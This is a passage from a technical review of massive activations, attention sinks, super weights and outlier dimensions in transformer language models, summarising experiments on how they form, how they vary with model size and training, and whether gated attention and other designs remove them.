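Dividing by it gives the third column of the table. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a token whose massive activations are in about the same ratio but less than a third as large. Both examples ignore the gains.

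| Coordinate | First token | After normalisation | Weaker example | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger massive activation | 2,557 | 55.1 | 802 | 55.0 |
| Smaller massive activation | −1,507 | −32.5 | −477 | −32.7 |
| Typical other coordinate | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.014 |

The next block processes the two tokens almost identically, despite their different sizes. In the first example, the 4,094 ordinary coordinates make up only 0.002% of the vector's squared length, so almost nothing in the vector distinguishes "Summer" from any other word.

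Measurements confirm that the vectors converge. In LLaMA2-7B, the vectors of tokens about to develop massive activations differed before the step-up block, and their cosine similarity approached 1 after it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same in Qwen3-4B, on inputs ranging from question answering to mathematics. Qwen3-4B does not add a fixed start-of-text token before its input, so a shared first token cannot explain the similarity.

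### From a constant key to a sink

Only two of Summer's coordinates contribute noticeably to its key in an attention head, so

key ≈ 55·a − 32.5·b,

where a and b are the rows of the head's key matrix for those two coordinates. Both rows are fixed once training ends, so within a given head every token with massive activations has almost the same key in every text. An ordinary token's key combines all 4,096 rows and changes with the word and its context. Sun and colleagues found that the keys of tokens with massive activations usually occupy only one or two of a head's dimensions, of which LLaMA2-7B has 128. Their derivation leaves out the rotation that Llama models apply to queries and keys to encode position, so the keys of a first token and a later full stop also differ by that rotation.

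A sink also requires queries that point towards the constant key, because a token's score is the dot product of query and key divided by √128. In heads with a sink, most queries lie closer to the constant key than to ordinary keys, so it gets the highest score for almost any word. In the earlier example of an idle head, the score gap of 11.5 means that the sink's dot product is about 130 higher than those of other tokens. In other heads, the queries are about equally close to both kinds of key, and attention depends on the content of the text. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional projection of one head of each type. Such projections distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than their measurements of the vectors themselves.

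The order in which massive activations and the attention sink appear across layers is consistent with massive activations helping to create the sink. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compared the layer where the first token's largest value increases most with the layer where attention to that token increases most. The increase in value came two layers before the increase in attention in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

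GPT-2 forms its attention sink differently. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) attributes it to a constant added to every query, the first feed-forward block's effect on the position encoding, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. Llama models have no such constant and encode position by rotation, so this explanation cannot apply to them unchanged.

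### One coordinate as a switch

Mao and colleagues dispute the assumption that SiLU leaves the gate values nearly unchanged. For the first token in six models, they compared the vectors of gate values before and after SiLU by cosine similarity and by the ratio of their lengths. Both measures would be 1 if SiLU changed nothing.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
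| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

They conclude that the assumption holds approximately in LLaMA-2-7B only. However, they test all hidden units, while the quadratic formula needs SiLU to leave the gate value unchanged only in the few units that write the massive activation. A low similarity shows that many other units have closed gates, but growth could still be quadratic in those few units.

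Mao and colleagues' explanation starts with a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input, which they call the massive activation gating channel. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894. For one random text, this coordinate was 8.8 at the first token and between about −0.8 and 1.0 at the other tokens. Every other coordinate at the first token was below 2 in magnitude. They then fed the block random vectors containing a few large values. Massive activations appeared in the output when they moved the largest value to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742.

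They also prove what happens when one input coordinate x grows without limit and the others stay fixed. Hidden units with a positive gate weight on that coordinate open fully, and those with a negative one close, so

y ≈ x²·Σⱼ αⱼωⱼ,

where ωⱼ is the direction in which hidden unit j writes to the stream. For an open unit, αⱼ is the product of its gate weight, its up weight and the length of its column in W_down; for a closed one it is zero. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one unit accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared αⱼ. Its column in W_down already has the shape of a massive activation, with nearly all its size in a few coordinates. In the other five models, two or three units with similar columns share this role.

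The output therefore still grows with the square of the input, as Sun and colleagues said, but the formula no longer requires every gate to be open. If the direction s lay mostly along a single axis, (s·h)² would be roughly proportional to x², so we would also see a gating coordinate.

An intervention on LLaMA-3.2-1B suggests that s does not lie entirely along that axis. Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token with a range of values and measured the average attention the token received in the next layer. Attention was 0.89 at the coordinate's normal value of 8.8 and stayed near 0.89 down to −2.5, including at zero. At −7.5 and below, the massive activations disappeared, but the token still received about 0.46 of the attention. A sufficiently negative value can therefore stop massive activations from forming, but the sink does not need the coordinate to be large, so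 other coordinates must contribute too.

### One layer and its gains

Shi and colleagues trace massive activations to a single "massive emergence layer", which in Qwen3-4B is layer 7, whatever the topic or length of the input. They also describe a step that the derivation above does not show separately, because it folds the gains into the weights. At the emergence layer, the normalisation before the feed-forward block lengthens the first token's vector far more than other tokens' vectors, mostly in coordinates with large gains. The important coordinates are therefore already enlarged when the vector enters the feed-forward block.

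They removed each component in turn to separate the two effects. Without the normalisation, the massive activation still formed but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. This second result is hard to reconcile with an origin in a single layer, since something other than that block must have produced the large values. Sun and colleagues also found two step-up layers in Qwen2.5-7B.

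The papers agree on layer 7 for Qwen3-8B but differ on some Llama models. Shi and colleagues give layer 6 for Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 for its instruction-tuned version. Oh and colleagues give layer 2 for Llama 3 8B, as do Mao and colleagues for a DeepSeek model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The results may differ because each team identifies the layer differently.

Shi and colleagues also argue that such a constant first token makes attention too rigid. Their method, WeMask, zeroes the token's coordinates with the largest gains before attention. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking 10% of the coordinates weakened the sink and raised average accuracy on five tests from 64.4% to 64.9%. The same masking, applied without further training, slightly lowered all five reported scores for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Masking the coordinates with the largest values instead cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy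 on a set of science questions from 86.7% to 29.1%. This contrast between the two choices of coordinates is more useful than the improvement, which is small and does not appear in both models.

### A handful of weights

If a few hidden units are mainly responsible for the massive activation, removing them should badly damage the model. Oh and colleagues fed models a start-of-text token, found the five hidden units with the largest values in the step-up layer, and set their rows in W_gate and W_up to zero. In a second test, they kept only those rows and set all others in the two matrices to zero. The table gives average perplexity on three text collections, then average accuracy on five tests.

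| Model | Unchanged | Five units removed | Only those five kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.2; 73.0% | 122.7; 39.4% | 21.0; 71.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4; 80.1% | 7,707; 38.9% | 6.9; 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6; 81.3% | 1,135; 38.1% | 5.8; 76.4% |

The rows removed from the 8-billion-parameter model are about 0.0005% of its weights. Oh and colleagues call them massive weights and infer that pre-training concentrates on them, but the results do not require that conclusion. The model may be able to lose most of the units in one layer because it has many other layers, whereas all later layers receive the massive activation that the five units create.

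Gemma 2 models barely changed even when Oh and colleagues set both matrices in the chosen layer to zero. These models normalise each block's output as well as its input, which limits how large a value any block can add to the residual stream.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, narrowed the search to single entries of W_down. In Llama-7B, setting one such entry, a "super weight", to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut average accuracy from 70.1% to 35.1%. Removing 7,000 other large weights, some larger than this one, raised perplexity only to 6.08. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

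Removing the super weight shrank the massive activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues restored the activation but left the weight at zero, the model recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy. The super weight must therefore affect the model in some other way, probably by writing to the same coordinate at all the other tokens.

Size alone does not identify a super weight. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed the effect in two OLMo models but found that removing the largest weights from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it did no harm. Yu and colleagues instead located super weights by looking for sudden jumps in the inputs and outputs of W_down, so these two models might still contain some. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mao and colleagues found three hidden units acting together, which would make any single weight less important.

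### Different names for parts of one product

Most of these accounts describe parts of the same term in the feed-forward block, Dₖᵢ·(gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h).

| Work | Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (2026) | Spike direction | The direction s that gᵢ and uᵢ nearly share |
| Mao and colleagues | Gating channel | One coordinate of h with a strong effect on both products |
| Shi and colleagues | Emergence layer | The layer where this happens, including the gains that shape h |
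| Oh and colleagues | Massive weights | The rows gᵢ and uᵢ |
| Li and colleagues | Super neuron | The hidden unit i |
| Yu and colleagues | Super weight | The single entry Dₖᵢ |

Three teams identified the same hidden unit in LLaMA2-7B, number 7890 in the second layer. Li and colleagues noticed it because its rows in W_gate and W_up have unusually large norms, and traced its output to coordinate 2533. Yu and colleagues list the weight from unit 7890 to coordinate 2533 as the model's only super weight. Mao and colleagues identify units 7890 and 10411 as the two that dominate the output when their gating coordinate is large. Sun and colleagues (2024) first found this model's massive activations in two coordinates, one of which is 2533.

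LLaMA2-13B shows the same agreement. Its super weight is in layer 4, the step-up layer in the table above, and writes to coordinate 4743, where Raman and colleagues measured a value of −1,211. The remaining disagreements are about how many units and layers take part, and how closely the simple formula fits each model. The formula is specific to SwiGLU. Sun and colleagues also obtained massive activations in models trained with other kinds of feed-forward block, so models can produce them in other ways.

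## Whether small models lack these phenomena

Massive activations form through softmax attention, a feed-forward block and an unnormalised residual stream, and a model with ten million parameters can have all of these. Researchers have found outlier dimensions, attention sinks and unusually large single values in models with well under 100 million parameters, but the single values are often too small to meet the usual definition of a massive activation.

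The table below orders the findings by model size. Several rows come from Pythia, a family of open models that EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens at every size. The measures differ:

- For outlier dimensions in BERT, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked at weights instead of activations. They counted a coordinate if its gain and its bias in a layer's final normalisation were both at least three standard deviations from the mean, in at least half of the layers.
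- For Pythia-70M, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, counted coordinates with at least five times the average variance, after fine-tuning the model on five tasks. The fairseq and LLaMA2 counts use the rule of Dettmers and colleagues.
- Under massive activations, a "ratio" is the largest magnitude divided by the median, and a "value" is the largest magnitude itself. Bondarenko and colleagues measured the values for BERT and OPT at the output of attention, in models they trained themselves.
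- Percentages in the last column are shares of attention heads with a sink at the first token.

A dash means that these studies give no figure.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Outlier dimensions | Massive activations | Attention sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 14M | 300B | – | Ratio 83 | Present |
| BERT-small | 29M | – | 2 | – | – |
| BERT-medium | 41M | – | 2 | – | – |
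| Model of McClendon and colleagues | 51M | 2B | – | Ratio about 400 | – |
| Model of Gu and colleagues | 60M | 20B | – | Present | 18% |
| Pythia-70M | 70M | 300B | 4 | – | Present |
| BERT-base | 109M | – | 2 | Value 735 | On separator tokens |
| Fairseq | 125M | 300B | 2 | – | – |
| OPT | 350M | 13B | – | Value 253 | – |
| Larger model of Gu and colleagues | 1B | – | – | Present | 45% |
| OPT | 1.3B | 13B | – | Value 428 | – |
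| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 300B | – | Ratio 2,350 | Present |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7B | 2,000B | 10 | Value 2,622 | 92% |
| Pythia-12B | 12B | 300B | – | Ratio 3,200 | Present |
| Fairseq | 13B | 300B | 7 | – | – |

Other studies have found massive activations in some small models. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* reports them in the early layers of Pythia-160M and of a GPT model trained only on Shakespeare. The standard 0.3-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues compared with V-scale had both sinks and massive activations.

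### When sinks appear in a small model

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues found attention sinks even in Pythia-14M, the smallest model they tested. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of the attention, averaged over the positions of a 64-token text. Uniform attention would give the first token about 7%.

The sinks form even when the text is meaningless, and 90% of the heads in LLaMA2-7B still had one on random tokens. Repeating a single token 64 times reduced the share to zero in the Llama and Mistral models, but it stayed at 62% in the largest GPT-2. Llama models encode position only by rotating queries and keys, so identical tokens have identical vectors in every layer. They all develop massive activations, so none stands out. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, and swapping the first position's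 vector with the fifth's moved the sink to the fifth token.

In one study, Llama-style models with 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings, developed attention sinks between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, or after 1 to 2 billion tokens. The sinks became stronger as training continued. Each run had 20,000 steps of about 1 million tokens, drawn from a pool of 5 billion, so the model saw each token about four times.

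In models trained for the same number of steps on a pool of only 50 or 100 million tokens, fewer than 1% of heads had a sink. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data and not to overfitting, but their evidence does not separate the two well, because those models began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when sinks would otherwise have appeared.

The learning rate had a large effect.

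| Learning rate | Steps | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.4% | 3.79 |
| 0.0008 | 20,000 | 32.2% | 3.70 |
| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.8% | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.3% | 3.67 |

The last model trained longest and predicts text best, yet it has the fewest sinks. So even at a fixed model size, neither the number of training tokens nor how well the model predicts text alone determines how common sinks are. The batch-size runs also support this. Increasing the batch size from 0.25 million to 2 million tokens, with the other settings fixed, gave the model eight times as many tokens and lowered its loss from 3.92 to 3.68, but the share of heads with a sink stayed between 16% and 18%.

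The training text also determines where the sink forms. In models trained with the same token second or third in every text, about 70% of heads had a sink at that position and none had one at the first. In models trained with the first two tokens randomized, the sink mostly moved to the second.

### Replacing softmax

Gu and colleagues used the same 60-million-parameter design to test whether sinks form because attention weights must sum to one. They replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score z into a weight 1/(1 + e^−z) independently of the other scores. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18.2% to 0.4%, massive activations did not form, and the loss was slightly lower (3.70 against 3.73). Because these weights don't sum to one, the team rescaled them before counting sinks. When they built that rescaling into the model, sinks returned in 30.2% of heads. The sum constraint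 therefore matters more for sinks than the exponential in softmax does.

At 1 billion parameters, the sigmoid reduced the share from 45.1% to 2.5% and again prevented massive activations, but the loss was slightly higher (3.10 against 3.07).

The team also kept softmax and gave each head an extra learned key with its value fixed at zero. Attention sinks moved from the first token to this key, and massive activations disappeared. Sun and colleagues (2024) had used both a learned key and a learned value, so the learned value seems unnecessary.

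### A growth law for massive activations

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed massive activations through the training of nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each layer they divided the largest magnitude anywhere in the layer's output by the median, and averaged over ten texts. No model has massive activations before training. Afterwards, the ratio in each layer follows

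r(t) = A·e^(−κx)·log x + K, with x = τt + t₀,

where t is the training step. A sets the height of the curve and K its long-run value, while τ and t₀ stretch and shift time. If κ is tiny, the ratio climbs like a logarithm. A larger κ makes it peak where κ·x·log x = 1 and then decline.

Both shapes occur in the 1-billion-parameter model. Values in the first three layers and the last one peak early and decline, while those in the twelve layers between them climb until training ends. The formula fits well, with an average R² of 0.984 over 188 layers (1 would be a perfect fit), though a formula with five adjustable parameters can match many smooth curves. The fitting procedure also requires κ to be positive, which forces every fitted curve to decline eventually. Any later peak in the middle layers is therefore an untested prediction of the formula.

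The team then tried to predict the five parameters from a model's design. The best predictors explained 85% of the variance in K and 66% in κ, but less than half in A and t₀. They explained only about 5% in τ, which strongly affects when the peak occurs. Models with fewer heads relative to their width tended to have a higher K. The Pythia models are poorly suited to establishing such effects, because many of their proportions change together with size.

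### The life cycle of the large coordinates

The ratio of a massive activation to the median can rise because the massive activation grows or because the median shrinks. McClendon and colleagues tracked both in a 51-million-parameter model. In one layer, the ratio rose throughout training, to about 400, even though the massive activation peaked near step 20,000 and then declined, because the median was falling faster.

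They also distinguished two properties of the sink token, the max-to-median ratio and the gap. The gap is the largest ratio between neighbouring values when the token's 15 largest coordinates are sorted by magnitude. For example, if the largest values are 50, 45, 40 and 2.4, the gap is 40/2.4, or about 17. A gap near 1 means the sizes form a continuum, with no separate group of massive coordinates.

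In Pythia-410m, the ratio mostly settled within about 10,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens. The gap grew from near 1 to about 17 and was still growing when training ended. Between step 16,000 and the end, the top three coordinates' share of the token's squared norm rose from 0.55 to 0.99. Medium-sized coordinates shrank at different times, while the top three grew and then declined slightly. Overall, the top three gained about 2.9 times what the others lost, so the total grew.

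The large coordinates also act jointly in producing the attention sink. At training step 16,000 in Pythia-410m, removing any one of the three coordinates that eventually became largest lowered average attention to the sink by at most 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

Further experiments on the 51-million-parameter model tested whether training maintains the massive activation in particular. When the researchers removed it and resumed training, it grew back, and when they doubled the weights that produce it, it shrank again. But training corrected the top 16 coordinates almost as much when they were enlarged together with the same effect on the token's root mean square, removing 71% of the excess, compared with 73% when only the largest coordinate was enlarged. The correction therefore seems to depend on the token's overall size,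 at least in a model where the large coordinates still form a continuum.

### Different seeds pick different coordinates

A random seed sets a model's initial weights and other random choices in training. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differ in their seed share none of their top three coordinates:

| Version | Top three coordinates |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
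| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The number of large coordinates, the layer where they first appear and the position of the sink also vary between seeds. Within a run, the coordinates that end up large are established early. In the default version, the three that were large at the end of training had taken the top ranks by about step 4,000 of 143,000. McClendon and colleagues could not explain why some coordinates that are large early in training stay large and others shrink.

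Outlier dimensions in BERT vary in the same way. Kovaleva and colleagues found that two published copies of BERT-base with the same configuration have outliers at different coordinates and with different signs. Their own BERT-medium has one outlier dimension, while Google's has two.

### What weight decay controls

McClendon and colleagues resumed training of the 51-million-parameter model from a point near the peak, with and without weight decay. The median magnitude at the sink token kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the usual declining rate. The massive activation was noisier and only levelled off at a constant learning rate.

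They then varied the decay strength λ from 0.05 to 0.4. The peak came earlier with stronger decay, by roughly the same number of steps for each doubling. They explain the 1/√λ relation for the peak's height as a balance between the optimiser, which pushes the weights that write to the coordinate outward with a drive D, and decay, which pulls those weights back in proportion to their size. If the coordinate's magnitude m is proportional to the size of those weights, growth stops when D is proportional to λm. If D also weakens as 1/m, then m ∝ 1/√λ. The researchers inferred the 1/m dependence from the measured peaks, so the explanation is consistent with the square-root relation but does not predict it independently.

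Adam supplies most of that drive. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradient would make the writing weights grow at a rate of only about 0.0001, far too slow to offset a decay of 0.01. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which greatly enlarges small but steady gradients. With this rescaling, the large coordinates grow fast enough to offset decay, while randomly chosen ones do not.

In the 60-million-parameter models of Gu and colleagues, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with an attention sink from 18% to 41%. Sinks became rare only at 2.0 and above, where the model predicted much worse. Over a similar range, stronger decay makes massive activations smaller but sinks more common, which is another reason to count them separately.

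### Why small models can appear to lack them

Small models can seem to lack massive activations partly because the definition uses fixed thresholds. Sun and colleagues (2024) require a magnitude above 100 and about 1,000 times the median. In Pythia-14M, a few values clearly stand out, but they are well below 100 and their ratio to the median is 83. The 51-million-parameter model also fails both tests, with a ratio of about 400 and a peak value of only about 45, as implied by the weight measurements that McClendon and colleagues report.

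The limit of 100 is especially arbitrary in a pre-norm model. Dividing the embeddings and the output of every block by ten would leave each block's normalised input almost exactly the same, and the model would make the same predictions, but an activation of 500 would become 50 and no longer count as massive. The ratio avoids this problem, but it rises from 83 to 2,350 between Pythia-14M and Pythia-1.4B, so a cut-off of 1,000 makes a gradual increase look like a sudden appearance.

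The other reason is that researchers often train small models only briefly. The 60-million-parameter model had no sinks before about 1 billion tokens, and *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (2021) suggested long pretraining as a likely cause of the outliers in BERT-base. The gap takes even longer to appear. The 51-million-parameter model has no clear gap, but it was trained on only 2 billion tokens. Pythia-410m has hardly any gap after the same number of tokens, which it reaches at step 1,000. The smaller model also had a weight decay of 0.1, compared with 0.01 for Pythia-410m. If the square-root rule extends that far, this difference alone would reduce the smaller model's peak to about a third.

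### What grows with size

The max-to-median ratio grows with model size, and training length cannot explain the trend. All Pythia models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the small ones had far more training tokens per parameter. McClendon and colleagues trained three models with 51, 203 and 380 million parameters on 2.0, 0.7 and 0.2 billion tokens respectively, and the ratio again rises with size even though the larger models had less training data.

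But most of this growth happens well below 6.7 billion parameters. In Pythia, the ratio rises 28-fold from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then only another 36% from there to 12 billion. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues describe a plateau after 1 billion and a second, smaller rise beyond 6 billion.

The trend with model size is less consistent for sinks. Larger Pythia models have more sinks, but LLaMA2-13B (91.7%) has about the same share as LLaMA2-7B (92.5%). The largest values that Bondarenko and colleagues measured in OPT do not rise steadily with size either. They were 340 at 125 million parameters, 253 at 350 million and 428 at 1.3 billion.

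Larger BERT models depend more on outlier dimensions. When Kovaleva and colleagues set the normalisation weights of all outlier dimensions to zero, loss rose by 0.67 in BERT-small, 1.21 in BERT-medium, 2.23 in BERT-base and 3.21 in BERT-large, multiplying perplexity by about 2, 3, 9 and 25. Removing the same number of random coordinates added at most 0.04 to the loss. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of size, because deeper models lost weights in more layers and BERT-large lost three coordinates while the others lost two.

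### Separating size, tokens and loss

Larger Pythia models also predict better, so the rising ratio could be an effect of size or of lower loss, as Dettmers and colleagues suspected for outlier dimensions. An easy first test would be to compare a small model at the end of training with a larger one at the checkpoint where it had the same loss, using the 154 checkpoints saved for each model. However, the larger model's learning rate would still be declining at that checkpoint, and the learning-rate schedule itself affects activation sizes.

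To test this properly, researchers would train models with, say, 50 million, 200 million, 800 million and 3 billion parameters. They would train each size for several token counts, with a complete learning-rate schedule in each run, and keep the data, context length, optimiser and weight decay the same. Each combination of size and token count would need several seeds, because the number of large coordinates varies between seeds. The researchers would measure the max-to-median ratio, the gap and the share of heads with a sink, none of which depends on the overall scale of the residual stream, and would set the threshold for outlier dimensions relative to the model's width.

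This grid would separate size from tokens but not from loss, because size and tokens together largely determine the loss when the recipe is fixed. The experiment therefore needs another way to change the loss, such as cleaner or noisier training text. A different learning rate would also change the loss, but the runs of Gu and colleagues show that the learning rate affects sinks directly, and text quality might too. If models with equal loss had similar outliers regardless of size, under both ways of changing the loss, then loss would be the better explanation. If larger models still had more extreme values at equal loss and equal token counts, size would have an effect of its own.

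## Whether large models can do without massive activations

If scale made massive activations unavoidable, a large model without them would predict text worse. Researchers have tested this by deleting the values from a trained model, as Sun and colleagues (2024) did in LLaMA2-7B, and by training models in which the values never form. Deletion shows what one particular model depends on. Its later layers were trained with the large values present, so the damage doesn't show that a differently trained model would need them. Training from scratch tests that directly but takes much more compute.

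### Models with 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch

Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, usually on 100 billion tokens, and changed one part of the design or training recipe at a time. The table gives each model's perplexity, the share of its heads with an attention sink, and its largest activation.

| Variant | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
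|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalising only queries and keys at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head's output | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
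| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second, third and fourth rows show that massive activations can shrink by a factor of 7 to 40 while attention sinks remain and perplexity is no worse. At width 4,096, no coordinate of a normalised block output can exceed 64 times its gain, so a value in the thousands would need large gains or contributions from many blocks.

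DynamicTanh replaces each coordinate x with γ·tanh(αx) + β, where α, β and γ are learned. It treats every coordinate separately, so one huge value cannot shrink the others as it can under RMSNorm. The model still used the first token as a sink, so it must have marked that token in some other way.

The last row shows the reverse. Computing the training loss only on positions with at least 1,000 tokens of context removed most sinks but increased the largest activation tenfold. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough for the prediction. This model and the gated one have the same perplexity, although their largest activations differ by a factor of about 200.

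The type of feed-forward block mattered less than the SwiGLU amplification account might suggest. A model with an older two-matrix GELU block had a largest activation of 3,369 and the same perplexity as the SwiGLU model. The largest activation still reached 688 in a model with a single linear map in place of the feed-forward block, and 637 in a model with only attention layers. In both, the values built up over several layers, and both predicted text worse.

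Head size had a strong effect. With 32 heads, reducing each head from 128 dimensions to 8 lowered the share of heads with sinks from 46.0% to 4.1% and the largest activation to 291, but raised perplexity to 11.3. Part of this effect came from lost capacity. When the researchers kept the total number of dimensions fixed and split it into 512 heads of 8, the share of heads with sinks fell to 11.0% and perplexity rose only to 10.7. This fits the geometric account, in which a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from all other keys.

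The results are limited by training runs only a twentieth as long as LLaMA2-7B's. The tables give one figure per variant, so a difference of 0.1 in perplexity may be due to chance. They also give no medians, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall from 3,818 to 153 is a fall relative to the median.

The DynamicTanh result also conflicts with another experiment. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and found that DynamicTanh cut the largest activation from 6,000 to 73 but raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216, an increase of about 29% in perplexity. The learning rate may explain the difference. Their standard model trained at a peak rate of 0.0043, while the DynamicTanh model diverged at anything above 0.0005. The models with 7 billion parameters used 0.0003, where both designs are stable. If so, the large activations let a standard model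 train at a higher learning rate but are not themselves needed for good prediction. Adding gates to attention and to the DynamicTanh step reduced the gap in loss to 0.018.

### Gated attention

Bondarenko and colleagues had tested gated attention, which lets a head contribute nothing without a sink, in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested it at much larger scale, with the formula

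Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X·W_θ).

Y is the head's output, X is the current token's normalised vector, and W_θ is a learned matrix. The sigmoid σ turns each entry into a factor between 0 and 1.

They compared about 30 variants, using dense models with 1.7 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion. A mixture-of-experts model splits its feed-forward blocks into many small networks and uses only a few for each token, so these models use about 2.5 billion parameters per token. The table shows results for the larger models after training on 400 billion tokens. The activation column gives the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers, so it is not comparable with the previous table.

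| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One factor per entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One factor per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Factors shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values, before attention averages them | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
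| Factors limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The sink disappears only when each head can close its own gate for the current token. In the best variant, the gates were mostly closed, with an average factor of 0.116. If the gate cannot go below 0.5, both the sink and the massive activations remain nearly intact. Gating the values nearly removes the massive activations but leaves 29.7% of attention on the first token, which is further evidence that the two phenomena are separable.

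Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern at 7 billion parameters. A gate computed from the current vector removed most sinks, but a gate computed from the token's position left sinks in 41.1% of heads, and one computed from the token's original embedding left them in 31.1%.

Losing the sink does not account for all of the improvement in perplexity. The model whose gate was limited to factors above 0.5 kept its sink and still achieved almost half of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues (2025) attribute this part to the nonlinear step that any gate adds between two linear maps. Extra parameters explain little. The version with one factor per head adds only 1.6 million, and adding four experts with 400 million parameters lowered perplexity only to 5.964.

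The benefit lasted through 3.5 trillion tokens of training, after which the gated dense model had a perplexity of 6.130, against 6.180 for the standard one. Gating also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model at a learning rate of 0.008, the standard version diverged and the gated version trained normally. With their context extended to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-context test and the standard model scored 31.7.

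A gate on attention does not remove outlier dimensions. In the 2-billion-parameter models of Qiu and colleagues (2026), it lowered the largest activation only from 6,000 to 2,800, and they attribute the remaining size mainly to outlier dimensions. Adding a second gate after each normalisation step lowered the maximum to 430 and reduced the loss by a further 0.006. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters that already had gated attention, the second gate also raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8 after 500 billion training tokens.

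### What released models contain

Several of these designs are used in released models, including the learned sink in OpenAI's gpt-oss and the output normalisation in Google's Gemma 2. The conference version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* states that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the gate on head outputs, and Qwen3.5 uses one too.

For *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 released models on the same 5,000 texts. The table combines some of their results with Qiu and colleagues' (2026) figure for Qwen3-Next. The value for Qwen3.5-27B is calculated from a ratio that Chen and colleagues report.

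| Model | Relevant design | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Standard attention | 35,328 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Standard attention, mixture of experts | 1,512 |
| Qwen3-Next | Gate, some linear attention, mixture of experts | 38.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Gate, some linear attention | about 1,850 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Gate, some linear attention, mixture of experts | 132 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Learned sink, mixture of experts | 43,008 |
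| Gemma 2 27B | Output normalisation | 157,696 |

Maximum activations differ by a factor of more than 1,000 between models of similar size, so parameter count cannot be the main factor. Within a family, though, larger models usually have larger maxima. The highest value in the survey was 696,320, in Gemma 3 27B.

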